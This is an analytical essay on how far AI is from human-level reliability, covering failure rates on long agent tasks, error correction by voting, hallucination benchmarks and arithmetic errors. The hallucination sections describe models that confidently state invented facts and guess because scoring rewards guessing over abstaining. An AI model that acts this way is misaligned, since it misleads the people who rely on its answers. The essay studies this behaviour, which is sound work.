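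Repeated runs can help with this extrapolation. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. Two one-hour successes are easier than one two-hour success if the hazard rises during a task, because the second hour is then riskier than the first, and harder if the hazard falls. If the time to failure within a single task follows a Weibull distribution with shape *k*, the chance of two successes at length *t* equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*.

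Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. The test indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data and for nine of ten in the newer data. In the newer data, it indicated a rising hazard for none of the models when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths METR had measured with human testers.

The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR's curve has the right form. Even if these assumptions hold, a rising hazard could mean either that errors compound as an agent works or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. Telling these apart would require running agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

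For dating human-level AI, the mixture of tasks matters more than the direction. The typical leading model in the newer data had a *k* of about 2. If that is right, then for tasks of one fixed kind, the 99% horizon is about a ninth of the 50% horizon, and the delay is a little over a year. Most of the longer delays in the table would then come from variety among tasks, and an employer who could tell the easier kinds from the harder ones could hand the easier ones to AI much sooner. Zhao also cites an October preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which finds that the ordinary 50% horizon is only about 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time, a difference of about five months of progress.

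### Counting errors step by step

A long task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, and experiments that score each step can test whether those mistakes must accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words with a number beside each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so every failure was a failure of execution.

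If each step succeeds with the same probability *p* and the agent never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). This is Ord's model with steps in place of minutes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a 50% horizon of 693 steps.

The models did worse than the formula predicts. Almost all of them got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they chose. The more wrong answers they planted, the more mistakes the models made afterwards, and larger models were just as susceptible.

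Wrong answers in the record did not lower the accuracy of reasoning models, so a change in training, rather than an increase in size, had removed one cause of accumulating error. In a harder version of the task, where the model had to add up many numbers in one go, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

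Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from nine older models. Assuming a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain, looking up each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links but only 27% of the time with 16. Mittal argues that collapse on long enough tasks is therefore a mathematical certainty. This is true only for an agent that cannot recover from its errors, and it does not establish how long the task has to be.

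Mittal also reports a rising hazard, based on accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. However, those averages include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, whereas the hazard is the chance of failure among agents that have not yet failed. The study's projections also need care, because an accuracy of 61% per step implies 2% success over eight steps (0.61^8), while Mittal projects 42%. Averaging over reliable and unreliable models might explain the higher figure, since the success rate of a mixture declines more slowly, but then no single rate per step describes the agents.

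A single error rate can also hide which of a model's abilities are failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps and scored its abilities separately. The model never miscounted the entries in 8,000 steps, and its errors in adding numbers and copying codes stayed at around 0.4% per step. But its chance of misjudging whether it had seen an entry before rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

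Part of that rise came from the task, because only entries late in the ledger could repeat one from 150 or 300 steps earlier. When the repeated entry was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed no more repeats in the second half than in the first. It also raised more false alarms as the list of past entries grew.

The perfect counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step. In a separate test, Serval planted a wrong count in the record. Left alone, the error persisted indefinitely, but an exact reminder of the true count at each step corrected it within two steps. An ordinary program can keep a count, so a good harness could prevent this kind of error without changing the model.

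Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On 13-stage sequences, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code each scored about a fifth as high as they did on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex CLI, so the harness made a large difference here too. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long sessions of data analysis, errors specific to long work made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures. The largest group was earlier mistakes that spread to later answers, and plain forgetting was less common.

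But performance does not always fall much as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average share of the work that the models completed correctly fell from 90% to 44% in software engineering but only from 74% to 71% in document processing. A delay estimated from METR's software tasks may therefore be too long for other kinds of office work, though these models did worse on the shortest document tasks than on the shortest software tasks.

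### Correcting errors by voting

If an agent can correct each mistake before the next step, errors need not accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that Marcus had used as evidence of a missing ability. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

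The system had several fresh copies of the model propose each move independently. Each copy saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from runs where the reasoning had gone wrong.

If each vote is right with probability *p* and the wrong votes all agree (the worst case), requiring a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). If *p* is 99%, the system would probably fail within the first hundred moves without voting. With a lead of three, it makes a wrong move about once in a million and has a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle perfectly. With a lead of four, that chance is 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very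 long tasks need only slightly more votes per step than short ones.

Voting works only under certain conditions:

- The right answer must be more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a three-vote lead reduces its accuracy to 23%.
- Different attempts must not share the same mistakes. One move in the million needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.
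- Someone must know how to divide the task into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy.
- The system must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle and hard for a paragraph or a research plan.

The steps also have to be small. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps in a row are all correct only 37% of the time, and the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the results of long calculations hardly helped.

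The experiment also bears on Marcus's argument. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same when they added discs, as one would expect if models failed larger puzzles by accumulating small errors. But they gave each copy of the model the current position of the discs, so the test did not show that one model could keep track of the puzzle on its own.

Voting therefore removes random errors but not those a model makes on every run, as GPT-5 did on some METR tasks. The method could make AI reliable on long, well-specified tasks years before a single agent reaches the same reliability unaided. It helps much less with choosing a research direction, because nobody can list the steps in advance.

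### How reliable people are on the same tasks

The 99% standard is far above what METR's human testers achieved. Ord reads METR's 2025 data as showing that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At 12 hours they succeeded more than 20% of the time, whereas a constant hazard rate would predict about 6%. Hamilton put the human *κ* at 0.37, well below that of any leading model, and suggested that people are better at correcting their errors as they go.

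The difference may be real, but Ord notes that it could also arise because the human curve combines people of different ability, while each model has its own curve. If the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the more skilled testers, the group's hazard rate appears to fall even if no individual's does.

The human curve also shows why extrapolating to very high reliability is risky. With a *κ* of 0.37, the 99% horizon is about 1/93,000 of the 50% horizon, or less than a tenth of a second for people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half. Yet people fail trivial tasks only about once in 100 to 200 attempts, so their true 99% horizon must be at least several seconds and is probably longer. The curve fits people well in the middle of the range but underestimates their 99% horizon by a factor of a hundred or more, and there is little reason to trust its 99% estimates more for AI.

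On long software tasks, leading models may already match these testers. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its 50% horizon of about 12 hours is eight times the testers'. That does not mean it is more reliable than a professional at work, who knows the codebase, can ask colleagues and has a stronger reason to persist than a paid, timed tester.

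A 99% success rate is about the human standard for trivial tasks and well above it for a day's work. An AI can err about as often as people do and still qualify as Legg's Minimal AGI or the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, so a forecaster of either milestone has no reason to add the full delay for reaching 99% success on long tasks. The full delay is relevant to forecasts of unsupervised work where one failure could do great harm, such as running a power grid. People make such work highly reliable through checklists, second opinions and tests, and AI systems can use the same methods.

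Even partial checking shortens the wait considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its failures. Only 1% of the work then goes out wrong, so an employer who needs 99% reliability can use the agent's 90% horizon. With a constant hazard, the 90% horizon trails the 50% horizon by one year, while the 99% horizon trails it by 2.2 years. On METR's curve with the tenfold gap, the lags are 1.9 and 3.9 years. But the reviewer has to be able to recognize a failure, which can take almost as much skill as doing the work when tasks are long and have unclear goals.

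## What factual errors show about the distance left

Language models often state invented facts as confidently as true ones, which makes their work much harder to review than if they flagged the doubtful parts. Forecasters who predict an early date for human-level AI can treat these hallucinations as a side effect of how companies train and test models. Those who predict a later date can treat them as a sign that models can't detect gaps in their knowledge, which would be a serious obstacle to working without supervision.

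### Where the falsehoods come from

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of training.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has learned them can write correct sentences it has never seen. But because birthdays follow no pattern, a model can't work out someone's birthday if the documents never mention it. A model that completes "She was born on" in the style of its training text will supply a date anyway, and will be right about one time in 365.

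Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from it, so a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model will seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it.

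Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, according to how probable it makes each. On an even mixture of the two, the model's error rate when it writes is linked to its error rate when it sorts:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. For a birthday it is 2/364, because the correct date and "I don't know" are both valid. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. For facts without a pattern, sorting valid answers from wrong ones is little better than tossing a coin, so nearly everything the model writes about them can be wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

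The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Companies also train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this effort.

### When a guess pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the other gave only a little.

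Suppose a model is 20% confident of an answer. A guess earns 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns none. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points more than one that always abstains, but it also makes about 80 false statements.

If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess made with confidence *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Guessing and abstaining are equal when this is zero, which gives:

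*L* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

At 20% confidence, guessing and abstaining have the same expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of a point. Any larger penalty makes abstaining better. A one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and penalties of three and nine points raise that threshold to 75% and 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a simple remedy for hallucinations. Each model answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, checked whether its two answers to each question agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The incorrect share is the model's score without a penalty minus its score with a one-point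 penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that cared about its rank on an ordinary leaderboard would not have used it. But with a one-point penalty, the check raised every model's score.

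By abstaining on some questions, GPT-5 reduced its wrong answers by 30 points and its right answers by seven. Abstaining at random would have removed about 33 points of right answers for the same reduction in wrong ones. Asking twice therefore revealed a good deal about which questions the model could answer correctly, and its default behaviour made little use of this information. This is strong evidence that incentives caused many of the errors.

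Other results from the same experiment are less encouraging. When the prompt said that a wrong answer would lose three or nine points, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong even with the check. The check could not catch a false answer that the model gave consistently, just as retrying did not help GPT-5 with the METR tasks it always failed.

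### Error rates across generations

The most useful recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, all meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

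Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reported an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. The model therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, not 86%, because the hallucination rate applies only to the 43% it did not answer correctly.

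The benchmark also has an index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated using this index because Artificial Analysis did not state them directly.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
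| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 62% | 51% | about 19% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. It rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, yet the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. A model can also get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but ranked far from the top in accuracy.

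Several new models have answered more factual questions correctly than their predecessors without becoming more likely to decline questions they can't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, but it had the same 88% hallucination rate as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose strongly with model size, but Jackson and colleagues found no dependable link between a model's general ability and its hallucination rate. The older Llama 3.1 405B had a better index score than several newer and generally more capable models.

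Some newer models answered more questions correctly but also made more confident errors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted the same pattern in Fable 5.1, which answered 1.8% more of the questions correctly than Fable 5 and another 1.8% incorrectly. If these were mostly additional attempts, they succeeded about half the time. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, such guesses leave the score unchanged, and the two models' index scores were level, although a user who needed 90% confidence would have preferred the older model.

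The newest OpenAI and Google models break this pattern. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly higher accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI's own tests also show a lower rate for Astra, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the published figures kept changing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then revised them again.

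Google's improvement is larger. Its models' hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, one version of Gemini 4. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon had the best overall score, 54, even though Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly. Excluding partially correct answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right, compared with about 75% for Fable 5.1 and 44% for GPT-5.

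In October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not strictly comparable with older ones. But the change lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain Google's gains.

Carbon may have given fewer right answers because it was cautious. Another version, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its overall score was below the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The published results don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

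Other tests of memory also use questions selected for difficulty. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude each answered less than half of SimpleQA correctly when OpenAI released it in 2024. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro got 71%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions, made partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) covers only facts that appear in Wikipedia, but it keeps the questions that are hard for models. Error rates on these tests will be higher than those most people see in everyday use.

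### Answers from memory and answers with search

Professionals look up what they don't remember, and AI systems can do the same. If hallucination were mainly a memory problem, web access should remove most of it.

Researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested how often AI models hallucinate using Halluhard, a set of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were about 54% and 38%. These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, because Halluhard requires longer answers with several claims and sources.

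Search was best at preventing invented references. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's references that were wrong from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A model that cites a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain has failed to check its claim against a text it could have read, which is a different fault from being unable to recall someone's date of birth.

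Longer answers are more likely to contain errors because each claim adds another chance of a mistake, as each step does in a long task. Halluhard found that models which reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers, with more claims to get wrong. According to bb.lv, OpenAI found a similar result when it tested GPT-5.5 on conversations where users had reported factual errors. Individual claims were correct 23% more often than with GPT-5.4, but the number of errors in the answers fell by only 3%.

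Kalai and colleagues also warn that search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a confident guess over admitting failure.

### Which reading the data support

Someone who expects human-level AI soon can argue that hallucinations have known causes and practical remedies, such as rewarding models for abstaining and letting them look things up. People misremember too, and Kalai and colleagues point out that students bluff in exams. Human-level work also doesn't require anyone to recall expert facts from 42 fields. A typical lawyer would get far fewer of the AA-Omniscience questions right than Fable 5.1 did.

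But that lawyer would probably say "I don't know" to most of them. This matters to people who expect a longer wait, because an employer can leave someone unsupervised if that person recognizes when to stop and ask. After years of work on the problem, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge" for all large language models. Marcus's claim that models lack a stable picture of the world would explain why the problem persists. The Princeton tests of agents also fit this reading, since on open-ended tasks newer models were hardly better at telling their right answers from wrong ones.

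If incentives are the main cause, hallucination rates should differ widely between equally knowledgeable models and fall quickly when a developer prioritizes reducing them. A model should also be able to avoid many wrong answers while losing few right ones. If instead models can't judge what they know, rates should stay high across generations and developers, and a model made more cautious should lose about as many right answers as it would by refusing at random. Errors should also persist even when the correct information is available.

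For short answers from memory, the data now support the incentives explanation. GPT-5 could cut its wrong answers by 30 percentage points while losing seven points of correct ones, and the hallucination rate of Google's models fell by seven eighths in about a year. Rates among leading models now range from 11% to over 70%, which suggests that much depends on what each developer chooses to train for. Before GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, someone looking only at OpenAI's models could reasonably have concluded that the problem was permanent.

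The incentives have begun to change. AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests in the main index of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a confident error can lower a model's overall ranking. The firm's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. It is unclear whether these changes caused the recent improvement.

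For longer work with sources, the evidence is older and gives more support to the other reading. Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims even when it could search, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested remained overconfident despite clear penalties. Both experiments used models that have since been replaced, so the problem may have shrunk, but success at declining trivia questions is only indirect evidence of this. Checking a claim against a document is a separate skill, and most professional work depends on it more than on memory.

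Forgotten facts are therefore a poor reason to add years to a forecast. They matter even less for Automated Coder than for other milestones, because running a program exposes many false beliefs about how it works. Unsupervised work in law or medicine requires more factual accuracy. To be right in 99% of the answers it gives at its present level of knowledge, Gemini 4 Carbon would have to cut its wrong answers to about an eighth of their current number. Google made a slightly larger cut between Gemini 3 Pro and Carbon, but much of that probably came from the model declining questions when it was plainly unsure. The remaining errors are more likely to be ones the model makes consistently and confidently, which will be harder to remove.

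## What arithmetic failures show about the distance left

Arithmetic is a fairer test than trivia of Marcus's claim that language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires. A model that gets a stranger's birthday wrong may never have read the right date. Missing information is a less likely explanation for a multiplication error, because multiplication needs only the times tables and a method that children learn.

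### How a language model adds

Language models process numbers as tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number of up to three digits, so it processes 347 as one token, while Qwen models process the 3, the 4 and the 7 separately. A model learns to add during training by picking up whatever method helps it predict the next token, without anyone programming in the rules of addition.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, at around 92. Another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described a method it had not used, adding the units and carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

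Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the calculations of four older models to individual neurons. When Llama 3 works out 226 − 68, one neuron raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180, and other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. The correct answer, 158, ends up most probable because many of these neurons each raise its probability a little. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right. The researchers call this combination of weak rules a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general method or a memorized table. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which can encode both a number's size and repeating properties such as its last digit.

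Such methods tend to produce answers that are nearly right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems and made them answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which is close enough for an estimate but not for an invoice.

### Where a multiplication goes wrong

Long multiplication works column by column from the right. In each column, one adds the products of the digit pairs that belong there and the carry from the previous column, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest. For 62 × 79:

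| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 9 = 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 × 7 + 6 × 9 = 68 | 1 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 6 × 7 = 42 | 6 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes how the small model Qwen3-8B got 79 × 62 wrong even though it wrote out its working. It correctly found that 9 × 62 is 558 and 70 × 62 is 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The mistake was in the tens column, where it only had to add 5 and 4, with nothing to carry. After further training, the model got the sum right.

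The wrong digit, 5, is odd, like the correct 9, and this may not be a coincidence. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. The model seems to compute whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it computes the digit itself. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, so it does not hold for all models.

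Larger products are harder mainly because of their middle digits. The units digit depends on one pair of digits, and the size of the numbers gives a good idea of the first digit. But in a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on 10 of the 16 digit pairs, through a chain of carries. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small network on such problems and their answers. It learned the digits at both ends but never the four in the middle, and got fewer than 1% of the products right. A network with six times as many layers did no better.

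A network of the same small size got every product right when the researchers showed it the written steps and gradually removed them. It also learned to multiply when they trained it to predict the running total as a side task. Marcus is therefore right that making a network larger doesn't always teach it a missing method, but here a modest change in training did. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step depends only on neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable values is enough.

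### From three-digit products to 1,000-digit sums

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit products right and that its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on bigger ones, even when the training examples included the working. They concluded that models like these match patterns from their training and may be inherently limited on problems with many steps that depend on one another. In 2024 users found that leading chatbots often called 9.11 larger than 9.9, perhaps because software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

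Models have since become much better at arithmetic, even without written reasoning. On four-digit multiplication, which few people could do in their heads, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026).

When models write out their reasoning, they start to fail at much longer problems. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems on October 31, with 20 at each length. The table shows how many of the 20 each model got exactly right.

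| Model | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol got three of its 40 longest sums wrong. Those 40 sums had 26,000 columns in all, so it made about one error per 8,700 columns. A person working by hand would probably do worse. Arithmetic has therefore improved as the trend forecasters expected, and the remaining failures are no longer on problems that people find easy. Adding one column is trivial, but at three seconds a column, adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes 50 minutes of unbroken concentration.

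The errors still matter to anyone who relies on the answers. Most of Gemini's failures were easy to spot because it ran out of space before finishing, but all seven wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 looked like right ones. Some had a single wrong digit and one had 637, perhaps because the model had skipped a digit and shifted the rest.

Mohsenvand's own system got all 220 problems right with a far smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had solved 23 without extra training. An ordinary program shows the model three cells of a worksheet at a time, and the model supplies each digit and carry. Only 2,446 views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check them all. A proof in Lean shows that a model that gets every view right will be right on problems of any length, as long as the surrounding program works. Another proof shows that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee if the model can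 also read its earlier steps, as chatbots do. A chatbot's perfect score on 100-digit sums therefore can't rule out mistakes on longer ones.

This result partly supports Marcus's case for explicit rules. But it also shows that a small network can carry out an exact procedure if a program tracks which step the network is on.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple's researchers made a broader claim about long procedures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the study behind Marcus's essay on the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Critics suggested that the models had run out of room to write their answers. The researchers replied that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the models could have run out of room.

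The reply is convincing about space, and it also counts against the explanation that the model makes random errors at a constant rate. A model that made an average of one mistake every 40 moves would finish the 63 moves for six discs only 20% of the time (0.975^63), so it should have been failing well before seven discs. The error rate apparently rose with the size of the puzzle. It did not rise in the million-move experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, where a program supplied the position of the discs, so the most likely weakness is in keeping track of a long sequence, not in knowing what to do next.

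*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested whether the models knew the method by asking them for a program that would print the solution. Several leading models did this with very high accuracy for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it, but it would still be useful to a company that needed the moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a clearer fault in another Apple test, a river-crossing puzzle in which some starting positions had no solution.

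### Why the same systems can prove theorems

A model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did, and still make mistakes in addition, partly because it can retry a proof until Lean accepts it. In Mohsenvand's test, each model had one attempt at each sum, and nothing checked the result. Two Lean organizations certified the Riemann proof on November 21, the day after Alpöge released it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate covers the finished proof and gives little information about how many errors Claude made while working on it.

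Models also have a wider range of techniques to draw on than any one mathematician. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that this proof used many ideas "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. The full proof struck him as different at first glance. Claude also had help from a person, Alpöge, who steered it towards a promising approach before it went beyond parts of the mathematics that he knew.

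People's sense of what is difficult reflects human limits, such as a small working memory and a short life in which to read, and models have other limits. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared the two on 50 problems from a website whose puzzles require both mathematical insight and programming. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that as problems get harder, the effort of a machine's search grows much faster than a person's. To test this, they fitted the formula

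machine effort = *a* × (human time)^*b*

where effort is the number of tokens a model generates per correct answer and human time comes from the five fastest solvers. Gowers's proposal implies that *b* is above 1. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model set-ups, including all the strongest models on their own. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens.

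The comparison leaves out problems that a model solved less than half the time, so it shows that success gets relatively cheaper, not that models can solve everything. Holmes and Schmitt also suggest that models gain much of their advantage by writing code quickly. How long a problem takes people was still a reasonable guide to whether a model would solve it. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by half for roughly every four hours of human time. So among problems of one kind, those that take people longer are also harder for AI. This pattern doesn't hold across different kinds of work, where the same company's models can help settle a 167-year-old conjecture and also get a sum wrong.

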